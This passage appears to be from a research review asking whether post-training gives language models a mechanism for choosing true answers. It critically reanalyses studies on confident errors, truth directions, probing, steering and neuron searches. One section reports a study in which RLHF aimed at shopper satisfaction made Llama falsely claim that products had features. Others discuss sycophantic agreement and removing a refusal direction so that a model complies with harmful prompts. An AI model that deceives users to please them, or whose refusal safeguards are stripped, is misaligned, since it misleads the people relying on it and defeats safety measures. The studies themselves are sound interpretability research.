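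A model can give the same answer repeatedly without knowing whether it is true. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning* found that models often agree on wrong answers, both with each other and with themselves across samples. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers to questions on which the post-trained Mistral-7B had been confidently wrong. About 68% of these errors persisted at a moderate sampling temperature. The behaviour check therefore has to compare the model's answers with a reliable answer key.

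Scoring should also allow for different ways of expressing the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues let models answer freely and had a second model judge whether each response matched the reference answer. They tested this on MATH, a set of mathematical questions whose answers a rule-based program can check. Even when the judging model had only 1.7 billion parameters, its agreement with that program was 0.97, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Multiple-choice scoring reached only 0.26, mostly because models picked right answers that they could not produce on their own.

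The most informative questions are those where the base model knows the fact but still favours the distractor, and there may be few of them. Huang and colleagues checked how highly the post-trained Mistral-7B ranked the correct answer's first token when it was confidently wrong. The token was among the top two in 24% of cases on TriviaQA, whose questions were written by trivia enthusiasts. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and works, the figure was 10% and the median rank was 42. Many of these errors look like missing knowledge, which a mechanism for selecting true answers could not fix.

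Questions whose answers the model does not know are still useful as a control, because a mechanism for choosing true answers can't help when the model doesn't know which answer is true. If the margin rises as much on these questions as on the known ones, the likely cause is a difference in style or familiarity between true and false answers that is present in both sets.

### Does post-training improve the choice?

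The behavioural evidence for post-trained models is less favourable than their reputation suggests. Huang and colleagues compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. They always took the most likely next token and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. They counted an answer as confident if this mean was at least 0.95. The last column of the table gives the percentage of confident answers that were correct, calculated from their counts.

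| Model | Accuracy, before → after | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Precision of confident answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 2,378 → 4,133 | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 1,885 → 5,140 | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 1,406 → 4,996 | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 1,690 → 4,766 | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% |
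| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 2,727 → 6,727 | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% |

Confident errors increased by a factor of 10.0 to 35.4. Calibration also got worse. For Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.017 to 0.264.

Sharpening alone can produce the fall in precision. A calibrated base model might answer 100 questions with 97% confidence and another 100 with 80% confidence, and get 97 and 80 of them right. If training pushes the second group above the 0.95 threshold without changing any answers, 177 of the model's 200 confident answers are right, and its precision drops from 97% to 88.5%. If training also created a truth selector, it would add correct answers, but perhaps not enough to offset the drop. So falling precision neither supports nor rules out a truth selector.

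Accuracy is a better guide. When a model always takes its most likely token, uniform sharpening doesn't change its answers, but a selector should make them more accurate. Accuracy fell by 8 to 11 percentage points in these results, which fits neither explanation. Either post-training made some answers worse, or the comparison changed something besides the training.

The comparison is suspect because it conflicts with the same study's breakdown by dataset. In the breakdown, accuracy rises after post-training by 9 to 15 points in every model family listed. For Mistral-7B, it rises from 28.5% to 38.2% on PopQA and from 45.1% to 59.6% on TriviaQA. The overall figures and the breakdown cannot describe the same runs, because the base model's overall accuracy of 52.3% is higher than its accuracy on either of the two datasets that make up the total.

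The error counts differ as well. The post-trained Mistral-7B has 1,366 confident errors in the main comparison and 1,630 in the breakdown. Huang and colleagues also give 1,630 for the same model after an additional round of DPO, so the breakdown may describe a model with further training. Qwen3-8B's confident errors increase by a factor of 35.4 in one comparison and 10.0 in another.

Scoring errors may also have affected measured accuracy. The researchers used text rules to extract a short answer from each response, then looked for any name that Wikidata lists for the correct entity. A correct answer in an unlisted form counts as wrong, while a long response has more chances to include a listed name. Base and post-trained models format answers differently, so these errors may affect their scores differently. Two annotators checked 500 confident errors and confirmed that 98.6% were false,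 but they did not check the less confident errors or the answers scored as correct, which also affect total accuracy.

The increase in confident errors is much better supported than the change in accuracy. Even in the breakdown, Mistral-7B's confident answers fell from 99% correct to 85%.

### Separating the prompt from the weights

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the chat template, the standard wrapping that marks the user's and assistant's turns, caused the confidence. They ran three post-trained models with the template and with a prompt containing only the question. The base models had their usual prompt, with an instruction and two worked examples.

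| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat template | Post-trained, bare prompt | Share of excess remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

The last column is the number of extra errors under the bare prompt divided by the number under the template. For Mistral-7B it is (864 − 63)/(1,630 − 63), or 51%. Huang and colleagues concluded that changes in the weights account for most of the effect. Their counts hardly support this even for Mistral-7B, and for the other two models most of the extra errors disappeared without the template.

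The bare prompt is also a flawed control because it lacks the instruction and two examples in the base model's prompt, though Huang and colleagues describe the two prompts as identical. A fair comparison would give the base model and the post-trained model the same text. The template should then be varied separately, since a gain that depends on it fits the account in which post-training changes format or persona.

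Another of their experiments gives better evidence that the weights matter. The researchers trained the post-trained Mistral-7B further, using DPO on 3,000 preference pairs for ten epochs (passes through the data). Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first epoch to 2,409 after the eighth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. A modified version of DPO that limits how far the margin can grow produced 1,559 confident errors at the same point and kept accuracy at 47.6%.

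The DPO loss explains why a limit might help. Its slope with respect to the change in margin, Δ = *m* − *m*₀, is −βσ(−βΔ). This is negative for every finite Δ, so training always favours a larger margin, though less strongly as Δ grows. This argument covers only the answers in the preference data, but in this experiment margins also grew on unrelated factual questions. Ten epochs on a small set is a severe test, however, and the effect after one epoch was slight.

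### The change from stage to stage

Tülu 3 is useful for separating the stages of post-training because its developers released the model after each one. Its answers stayed at about three tokens at every stage, which matters because length affects this measure of confidence. A five-token answer can pass the 0.95 threshold with a first token at 0.80 if the other four are nearly certain. The figures below are percentages of all 22,267 questions, except for the precision and the first-token margin, which is the gap in logits between the two most likely first tokens.

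| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Precision | First-token margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (LLaMA-3.1-8B) | 6.49% | 0.28% | 96% | 1.26 |
| After SFT | 13.25% | 1.16% | 92% | 1.47 |
| After DPO | 21.29% | 2.79% | 88% | 1.78 |
| After RLVR | 24.62% | 3.83% | 87% | 2.02 |

The net increase in confident answers was 88% correct for SFT, 83% for DPO and 76% for RLVR. We would expect this decline if each stage pushed the next most certain group of answers over the threshold, since a fairly well calibrated base model is right less often in each successive group. Without counting the errors, one could easily mistake the rise in confident correct answers, from 6.49% to 24.62%, for a growing preference for truth.

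In a second series based on Mistral-7B, confident errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after SFT and 655 after DPO. The drop after SFT is probably due to answer length. The SFT model answered in whole sentences, and ordinary variation in words such as "the" and "official" lowered the average probability. With a threshold of 0.80, the SFT model had slightly more confident errors than the base model.

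### Where the wrong margins open

Huang and colleagues then used the logit lens to look for the layers where confidence appears. This method applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the network ended there. In Mistral-7B, the gap between the top two tokens stayed near zero for roughly the first 26 of 32 layers. It then grew to more than 4 within a few layers on confident errors.

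The gap grew in the same way on confident correct answers, partly because the researchers selected only answers that ended with a confidence of at least 0.95 for both groups. The leading token also became final at a similar depth, on average at layer 28.4 for errors and 27.3 for correct answers (27.9 and 27.2 in the base model). The logit lens may miss information that earlier layers hold in a form the output matrix cannot decode, so a small gap in those layers does not show that the model had no candidate answer.

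The late layers are therefore a sensible place to look for the source of confidence, but these results do not show a component that separates true answers from plausible ones. The measured gap is between the model's first and second choices, whichever they are, not between the correct answer and its distractor. A truth selector would have to treat correct answers and confident errors differently. A simple probe did distinguish the two, but about equally well in the model labelled as base and in the model after ten epochs of DPO. Such probes can be fragile, but this one gives no sign that training added information about truth.

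### When training weakens the link to truth

Post-training can also make a model's statements depend less on the facts. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated shop, using Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded user satisfaction. They told the assistant in the prompt that the cheapest product had the feature the customer wanted, that it lacked the feature, or that it was unknown whether it had it. A second language model then classified the assistant's claim about the feature.

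Liang and colleagues measured the association between facts and claims with Cramér's V, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if one determines the other. It fell from 0.575 before RLHF to 0.269 afterwards. When the product lacked the feature, Llama-3-8B's rate of false claims that it was present rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. When the feature's status was unknown, the rate of claims that it was present rose from 20.9% to 84.5%.

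The researchers also estimated what the model believed from its first-token probabilities when it answered a multiple-choice question about the feature. They concluded that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, but not much more confused about them. In this report's terms, RLHF seems to have weakened selection by truth while leaving the representation largely intact. That interpretation depends on treating a multiple-choice answer as a belief, although the answer is also an output. The facts were in the prompt, so the experiment did not test recall, and a reward for satisfying shoppers is not typical of all post-training.

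The same data show why test sets need to be balanced. Where the product did have the feature, correct claims rose from 87.5% to 97.8%. A test with only such cases would have made this training look like an improvement in truthfulness.

As a further control, researchers who can run their own post-training should include a version that rewards equally well-written false answers. An informal experiment with Qwen 2.5 32B suggests why this is needed. The model guessed the gender of blog authors and explained its reasoning, and was wrong in 29% of cases. The experimenters then trained some copies on its correct reasoning and others on its plausible but wrong reasoning. On an unrelated test about subjects that the Chinese government censors, both kinds of training reduced the model's use of official framing by about 14 percentage points. Someone who had trained only on correct reasoning might have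 attributed this change to the reasoning being correct.

### Evidence for a gain

The best evidence for a real improvement is still GPT-4's higher score on TruthfulQA after RLHF and the rise in accuracy in Huang and colleagues' breakdown by dataset. Neither result establishes that post-training makes models better at choosing between matched answers. Answers can score higher on TruthfulQA for their style as well as their truth, and its questions may have been in the RLHF data. Huang and colleagues' breakdown conflicts with their study's main results, and some of the gain it shows could come from following the requested answer format more closely.

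A stronger test would use pairs with exchanged roles, include only facts the base model knows, and give both models the same prompt. Besides the margin regression, it should report the correct answer's share over a list of distractors, because a selector should raise that share even where the distractor was ahead. It should also set the smallest gain that counts in advance. If the gain is smaller than that, or appears only under the chat template, any component found later may be real but would not explain an improvement in choosing true answers.

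## Looking for a truth direction before and after post-training

A mechanism for choosing true answers over plausible ones would need some internal signal of which answer is correct. The best-studied candidate is a truth direction, a direction in activation space that separates true statements from false ones. If post-training creates this direction, researchers can start with it when looking for the mechanism. But post-training can at most have strengthened the direction or given it a new effect on the answer if the base model already has it.

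### From activations to a direction

To find the direction, a researcher runs the model on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in China". For each statement *s*, the researcher saves the residual stream vector *h*(*s*) at one layer and one position. This is usually the end of the statement, where attention has had the chance to collect information from all the earlier words. The truth direction is the difference between two averages:

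*t* = (1/*n*₁) Σ *h*(*s*) over the *n*₁ true statements − (1/*n*₀) Σ *h*(*s*) over the *n*₀ false statements.

Properties unrelated to truth, such as which city a statement mentions, roughly cancel when the two sets are balanced, but *t* still reflects any property that correlates with truth. For example, if the false statements tend to mention rarer countries, *t* will partly point from rare to common.

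The same vector can be used as a probe. A new statement's score is σ(*h* · *t*), where *h* · *t* is the dot product and σ is the logistic function, and a score above 0.5 counts as "true". Researchers often subtract the average activation first so that the boundary falls between the true and false statements. The test statements should come from topics that were not used to compute *t*, because a direction learned from statements about cities may only reflect which cities and countries go together.

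To test whether the output depends on the direction, the researcher steers the model by replacing *h* with *h* + λ*t* during a run and measures how the output changes. The factor λ sets the steering strength.

### Moving the direction between models

Du and colleagues ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They compared each base model with its instruct version and with a version whose only post-training was SFT on the open Tülu data. They took the direction from layer 12 in Llama and layer 13 in Mistral, using five sets of statements and keeping a sixth for testing. To test the effect of post-training, they also applied the base model's direction to the activations of the post-trained models. The table gives their results for Llama's instruct version, with probe accuracy in percent.

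| Test statements | Base probe, base model | Instruct probe, instruct model | Base probe, instruct model | Steering instruct, own direction | Steering instruct, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
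| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

On the instruct model's activations, the base probe did better than the instruct model's own probe on three sets and worse on three, and the two never differed by more than 3.8 percentage points. The differences were even smaller for the SFT version of Llama.

For steering, Du and colleagues showed the model four labelled examples and a new statement, and the model had to answer TRUE or FALSE. They added *t* to turn FALSE into TRUE and subtracted it to do the reverse. If *d* is the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over the false statements, the effect is

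(*d* after steering − *d* before steering) / (1 − *d* before steering),

so a shift from −0.9 to 0.7 counts as 1.6/1.9, or 0.84 of the greatest possible movement. The base direction and the instruct model's own direction had effects within 0.04 of each other on every set. In Mistral they were within 0.02. The Mistral SFT model contributed nothing, because it performed at the level of guessing on these statements and Du and colleagues dropped it.

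*Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific* (2026) supports the same conclusion for four model families. Tools built for TruthfulQA transferred in both directions between base models and their instruct versions. But that study first fitted a map from one model's activations to the other's, which Du and colleagues did not need to do.

These results make it unlikely that post-training creates the truth direction, but they do not rule out that it strengthens it. On the statements about cities, the same base direction classified 81.06% correctly in the base model and 95.91% in the instruct model. In Mistral the largest gain was on chemical symbols, from 75.22% to 84.19%. On most other sets the change was small. Du and colleagues did not investigate these gains, which may not mean that the direction became stronger. Their formula for the probe has no offset, so a shift in the average activation could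 change the accuracy even if true and false statements were no further apart. AUROC would be a better measure because it does not depend on where the boundary lies. It is the probability that a random true statement gets a higher score than a random false one, with 0.5 as chance level.

Du and colleagues' steering comparison of the two truth directions also lacks a control, such as a random direction or one fitted to scrambled labels. The two directions evidently have the same effect on the output, but how much of that effect is specific to truth remains unknown.

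### Where the facts sit

In the same study, Du and colleagues claim that post-training hardly moves stored facts. They used activation patching, as Marks and Tegmark had done, on pairs of statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied activations from one statement to the other and recorded log [P(TRUE)/P(FALSE)] after each copy. Averaging over 25 to 487 pairs gave a map of where in the model the activations affect the answer. In Llama, the maps of the base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 to 0.998, and the range for the SFT model was almost the same. The result also held for facts taken from the SFT data.

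The correlations are less impressive than they look because Du and colleagues first divided each map's range into 20 equal bins and set everything in the lower ten to zero. Most cells are then zero in both models and agree automatically. If the same tenth of the cells stayed above the cutoff in both models but their values (0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1) were unrelated, the correlation would still be about 0.77. The reported correlations are well above that, so the strong effects probably agree in size as well as place. But the comparison leaves out the weak effects, where a small new component might first appear, and single cells still differed by up to 0.5.

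Results were less consistent when Du and colleagues copied activations between models. Activations from the base model nearly always moved the post-trained model's output toward TRUE, but activations from the post-trained model often failed to do this in the base model. They conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of knowledge and develops new ones alongside them.

The post-trained activations therefore contain something new, or at least something the base model can't use. This could include a truth selector, a change of format, or a general shift in the activations that disturbs the base model regardless of the statement. Comparing the post-trained model's donor runs on true statements with those on false ones would help separate these possibilities.

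### Refusal and confidence under the same comparison

A method that finds no change is more convincing if it can find one elsewhere. Du and colleagues applied the difference of means to refusal, which makes it a natural positive control. They used 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. To suppress refusal, they removed the activations' component along the resulting direction at every layer. To induce it, they added the direction at one layer. They then counted how many of 100 answers began with a phrase such as "I can't". These are the results for the Llama instruct model:

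| Direction | Refuses harmful prompts after removal | Refuses harmless prompts after addition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The instruct model's own | 1% | 100% |
| The SFT model's | 36% | 98% |
| The base model's | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction barely works in the instruct model, while its truth direction worked as well as the instruct model's own. This contrast is informative but overstates how cleanly the two cases differ. The base model refused only 21% of harmful prompts, so its refusal direction may mostly separate harmful subjects from harmless ones rather than refusing from complying. Du and colleagues also chose the best token position for each model separately, so the base refusal direction came from the fourth token from the end and the instruct one from the last token, whereas the truth directions all came from the same position.

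Results from other models are also mixed. In Gemma-2-9B, removing the base direction lowered refusal of harmful prompts only from 98% to 87%. In Qwen-1.5-0.5B, it lowered refusal from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the chat model's own direction. Du and colleagues nevertheless count both as failures of transfer. In the SFT version of Llama, adding the base direction made the model refuse 85% of harmless prompts.

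Du and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons explain post-training's effect on confidence. These neurons, in the last MLP, rescale the logits much as a temperature setting does, with little effect on which token ranks first. The researchers identified the ten most likely entropy neurons in each model and found that the base and instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B shared eight of them. They concluded that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only weights, and the same neurons could fire more or less strongly after post-training, so post-training could still sharpen the output distribution through them.

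### Why a base model would have a truth direction

Pretraining doesn't label statements as true. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that a truth direction develops because it helps with predicting text, since false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event happened, 2.1% of the events with a definite label had not happened. If such events were spread at random, two events from the same article would both be false with probability 0.00044. The observed figure was 0.0009, about twice as high. One false statement is therefore evidence that others will follow, which a model can use to predict the rest of the text.

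They built a small artificial world to see whether this incentive is enough. Each training text has the form *x y x′ y′*, two subjects with one attribute each, such as "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can still predict *y′* better if it works out from *x* and *y* which kind of text it is reading. With very many attributes, the gain per text equals the binary entropy of ρ,

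−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ),

which is one bit at ρ = 0.5 and 0.08 bits at ρ = 0.99.

In a transformer with one layer, Ravfogel and colleagues could read the mechanism off the weights. Write *e* for the vector with which a token enters the model and *u* for the vector that raises a token's output probability. Let *g*(*x*) be the correct attribute of subject *x*, and *g*⁻¹(*y*) the subject to which attribute *y* belongs. Apart from positive coefficients, attention to *x* and *y* adds

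[−*e*(*x*) + *u*(*g*(*x*))] + [*e*(*g*⁻¹(*y*)) − *u*(*y*)].

If *y* is correct, *g*⁻¹(*y*) is *x* and *g*(*x*) is *y*, so the four terms cancel when their coefficients are equal. If *y* is wrong, all four terms remain, with a total squared length of 4 when the coefficients are all 1. The model then normalises the vector by dividing it by its length. The vector is shorter after a true statement, so the division enlarges whatever else it contains, including the prediction for *y′*. This makes the model more confident in the attribute it has memorised than it is after a false statement, when the prediction is flatter. The same normalisation also makes true and false texts linearly separable.

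When Ravfogel and colleagues let the network learn all its parameters, with ρ = 0.99, it memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches. The linear separation appeared after about 7,500 batches. It appeared even at ρ = 0.999, but not when every text was true. Small transformers trained on simple English sentences about real facts went through the same two phases.

Ravfogel and colleagues present this as one of several possible routes, and real text is much messier than the toy model's data. It is still an attractive explanation of why base models have truth directions, because it requires only what pretraining already provides. But two features of the toy model give reason to doubt that a truth selector could be built on such a direction. First, the signal mainly adjusts confidence in a memorised answer, which is closer to sharpening than to choosing between candidates. Second, "true"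 means the attribute that the training text most often gives for a subject, so a popular myth would count as true. This fits Krestnikov's finding that small models trained from scratch do not prefer correct solutions when the errors follow one consistent rule.

### From labelling statements to choosing answers

Du and colleagues steered only the model's true-or-false label for a finished statement, so their experiment doesn't show whether the direction also affects the model's choice between answers such as Perkins and Presley.

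Ravfogel and colleagues tested a model's answers more directly by asking Llama-3-8B to complete sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the correct language was 4.55 times higher after two true sentences than after two false ones. When they added three times the difference-of-means truth direction at layer 11, the probability of the correct language tended to rise, including after false sentences. A truth direction can therefore affect a pretrained model's answers.

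That slightly weakens the case that post-training creates the connection. The experiment covered one type of fact, and the researchers measured only the probability of the correct word. The probability of a plausible wrong answer, such as the language of a neighbouring country, might have risen as much or more, in which case the truth margin would not have improved. Repeating the experiment with matched pairs could settle this with little effort.

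In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared correct with incorrect answers, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They separated general directions, which track truth across many domains, from narrow ones, which work in only one. The domains included definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. To isolate the narrow directions, they removed the general ones from the activations and then trained new probes on each domain separately. Steering along a narrow direction raised the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the general direction slightly lowered performance.

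Ying and colleagues infer that the general direction may play no part in making the model's answers truthful. This weakens the case for a truth selector, which was appealing because one component could favour correct answers on every topic. If only the narrow directions affect the answer, there may be many small selectors, each closer to ordinary knowledge of a subject.

### How far a truth direction reaches

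Researchers looking for a truth direction in two models must choose a layer, a set of statements and a prompt, and each choice can change what they find. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, varied all three in four instruct models of the Llama and Gemma families. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a probe trained on statements about cities was nearly perfect from layer 4 onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. It had learned a feature that indicates truth in "Paris is in France" but falsehood in "Paris is not in France". This inversion disappeared in the middle layers.

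At layer 12 of that model, a direction that reverses when a statement is negated and one that does not each explained about a third of the variation related to truth. Du and colleagues took their Llama direction from this layer, and none of their six test sets consists of negated statements. The direction they successfully transferred from the base to the post-trained model may therefore partly reflect whether a familiar subject and object belong together. Researchers could easily repeat the transfer test on negated statements and in later layers.

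The type of task also matters. Poulis and colleagues found that directions learned from simple facts carried over to negations and to pairs of facts joined by "and", but not to statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany" before a list of five. A probe trained on two-city lists reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on the five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. Truth directions for arithmetic appeared later in the network and weakened as the number of operations grew. RLVR trains largely on problems of this kind, so a comparison limited to simple facts could miss what RLVR adds.

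Adding even a short instruction to the prompt can change the direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the statement, the new direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one for the bare statement. A researcher who gives the base model plain text and the chat model a question may therefore find two different directions and attribute the prompt's effect to post-training. Du and colleagues leave some doubt about which prompt format they used, since their main text describes computing the direction from prompts with four examples and their appendix describes using statements alone.

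A low cosine between two directions is also weaker evidence of a difference than it seems. Activations vary a great deal along some dimensions and hardly at all along others, and the ordinary cosine treats them alike. Ying and colleagues weight the dimensions by their variance. If *a* and *b* are two probe directions and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, their measure is

*a*ᵀΣ*b* / (√(*a*ᵀΣ*a*) √(*b*ᵀΣ*b*)).

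If two probes have directions *a* = (1, 1) and *b* = (1, −1), and the data has a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, their ordinary cosine is 0 but their weighted cosine is 99/101, or 0.98, and they will classify nearly everything alike. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Du and colleagues' cosines for refusal are therefore worth rechecking with the weighted measure, although their steering results do not depend on those cosines.

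Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested how much the separation of true and false statements depends on familiar wording. They added typos, changed the word order and translated the statements, then trained new probes on each altered version so that a failure would reflect the model's activations, not just a probe's failure to generalize to new text. As the wording became less probable to the model, the AUROC fell in every dataset and model family tested. The decline was about as steep on questions that the model answered correctly as on all questions. Its size varies a lot between analyses, even for the same model and benchmark, so the finding that AUROC declines is more reliable than any single estimate of how much.

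Negation did not weaken the truth signal in these tests, which suggests that earlier probes failed on negated sentences because of flaws in the probes themselves. Translation into French and Spanish weakened the signal considerably without making the text less probable, so familiarity cannot be the whole explanation. Tests with matched pairs of answers should still use a prompt that is equally natural for the base and post-trained models. A question wrapped in a chat template may be ordinary text for the post-trained model but unusual text for the base model, and that alone could weaken the base model's truth signal.

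In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) studied 16 open models, including chat versions, and found that common probes gave no reliable direction that transferred. They also found that models do not represent true and false as mirror images, and that statements that are neither true nor false have their own signal. A difference of means assumes a single axis with truth at one end. If that axis instead separates familiar facts from everything else, obscure truths will fall on the false side. A set of statements about invented places would help to check this.

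Ying and colleagues partly reconcile their results with the more optimistic studies. Their probes transferred well among the five kinds of truth, but failed almost entirely when a model changed its answer to please the user or had been told to play a dishonest person. But a probe trained on all the datasets together worked on every one of them. So when a probe fails to transfer, the model may still have a general truth direction that the probe's training data did not distinguish from other directions.

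### A new relation to an old direction

So far, post-training seems to leave the truth direction mostly unchanged, but it can change how that direction relates to other signals. Ying and colleagues trained probes on factual and logical truth and applied them to cases in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. The probes detected such answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama-70B and Llama-8B, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the respective chat versions. The representation of agreeing with the user had moved away from those of other kinds of falsehood in activation space. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives a possible reason in Llama-3.1-8B, where post-training amplified the components that carry a stated opinion but hardly changed those that retrieve the answer.

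The most detailed example is in *From Leniency to Suspicion* (AlDahoul and Zaki, 2026), which gave models political claims that a fact-checking site had rated, along with an invented profile of the person who posted them. Versions of the profile differed only in the person's job, such as line cook or accountant. A lower-status job made a claim slightly more likely to count as true in the base model OLMo-2 32B, but slightly more likely to count as false after post-training.

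To see what had changed, the researchers computed two directions in the base model, after SFT, after DPO and at the end of training. The status direction was the mean activation for lower-status posters minus that for higher-status ones, and the truth direction was, here, false minus true. Probes could identify the poster's job almost perfectly at every stage. The status direction did not grow, and it stayed similar to the base model's, with cosines of 0.69 to 0.76 in the deep layers. But its cosine with the truth direction in those layers went from −0.24 in the base model to about zero after SFT.

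Steering supported this reading. AlDahoul and Zaki added the status direction at its natural length, which is the average difference between the two groups of posters. This shifted the base model's judgements by −0.0097 probit units and the final model's by +0.0116, where 0.01 is about 0.4 percentage points near even odds. These shifts were close to the differences in the models' actual judgements, which were −0.0092 and +0.0137. Random directions and a direction for the poster's star sign had much smaller effects. The researchers had found the pattern on 400 claims after their original test narrowly failed, and they confirmed it on 400 new claims with predictions fixed in advance.

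This is close to what we would expect to see if a truth selector consisted only of a new connection. The status signal existed all along and kept its size, and only its effect on the verdict reversed, so a search for new directions would have found nothing. But the evidence for the connection is indirect. The cosine changed when the effect reversed, but AlDahoul and Zaki did not alter the cosine to see whether the verdict changed too. They could test this by removing the status direction's component along the truth direction and steering with the remainder.

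The effect is also tiny and depends on the training recipe. It appeared in two models trained with versions of the open Tülu 3 recipe. Meta's post-training of Llama-3.1 70B did not produce it, even though one of the two affected models started from the same base model. A search of the 866,138 SFT conversations did not reveal which data were responsible.

In their data, the gap between the models' scores for true and false claims without any profile widened in every family after post-training, in OLMo-2 32B from 0.79 to 1.46 probit units. Both a truth selector and sharpening would widen that gap. Training also changed the reaction to an irrelevant detail, a favourite-colour emoji in the profile, by up to 0.029, about as much as it changed the reaction to the job, so a small change in any margin means little unless it exceeds this kind of drift.

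The same design would work for the truth direction. A researcher could steer each checkpoint along its own truth direction, by that direction's natural length, and measure the truth margin on matched pairs of answers. If steering had almost no effect on the margin in the base model but had a clear effect after SFT or DPO, and the direction's length stayed the same, post-training would have connected a signal the base model already had to the choice of answer. Ravfogel and colleagues' result for Llama-3-8B suggests that steering may already raise the margin in the base model, so the researcher would have to compare the size of the effect across checkpoints.

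## Looking for neurons that separate correct from false answers

A truth direction shows that a model represents truth, but not which part of the network uses that information. A neuron is a more definite candidate for a truth selector, because a researcher can switch it off and see what changes. The best-known neuron search, *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), looked for neurons that are more active when a model is wrong. It reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether an answer is a hallucination, meaning plausible but false.

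### The H-Neurons procedure

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers to each of many TriviaQA questions. They kept 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly all ten times and 1,000 that it got wrong all ten times without declining to answer. This removed questions whose outcome depended on chance in sampling. GPT-4o then marked the tokens containing the actual answer, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

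Next they measured how much each MLP neuron contributed at each token. Write *z*ⱼ for the activation of neuron *j* and *w*ⱼ for its fixed output vector, so that the layer's output *h* is the sum of all the vectors *z*ⱼ*w*ⱼ. The neuron's share of that output is

share = |*z*ⱼ| ‖*w*ⱼ‖ / ‖*h*‖,

where ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. A neuron that adds a vector of length 0.2 to an output of length 10 has a share of 0.02. The researchers averaged each neuron's share over the answer tokens and, separately, over the other tokens.

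Finally, they fitted a logistic regression to the shares of all the neurons. The answer tokens of wrong responses were the positive examples, and the answer tokens of correct responses and all filler tokens were the negative ones, so that the classifier would not pick neurons that are active whenever the model states a fact. (The printed formula for the labels reverses this, but the text is clear.) The loss included an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights and sets most weights to zero. The neurons that keep a positive weight are the H-neurons.

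This procedure is not designed to find a truth selector. A share has no direction, so a neuron that pushes toward Perkins gets the same share as one that pushes equally hard toward Presley. If *u* is again the vector that raises a token's output probability, a measure tied to the truth margin would be

*z*ⱼ *w*ⱼ · (*u*(Perkins) − *u*(Presley)),

which is positive for the first neuron and negative for the second, though it ignores effects that pass through later layers. Positive weights also belong to neurons that are more active on errors. A neuron that fired for correct answers and promoted them would get a negative weight, and Gao and colleagues left such neurons out of their interventions.

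### What the neurons detect

The researchers tested the classifiers on single new answers, half of them correct. The table gives the percentage that each classifier labelled correctly, first with the selected neurons and then with the same number of random ones. BioASQ contains biomedical questions, and the last column is about things that do not exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap".

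| Model | Neurons selected per 100,000 | TriviaQA | BioASQ | Invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35 | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 1 | 81.0 / 61.1 | 69.5 / 52.8 | 86.6 / 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 / 62.0 | 71.0 / 56.0 | 71.9 / 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
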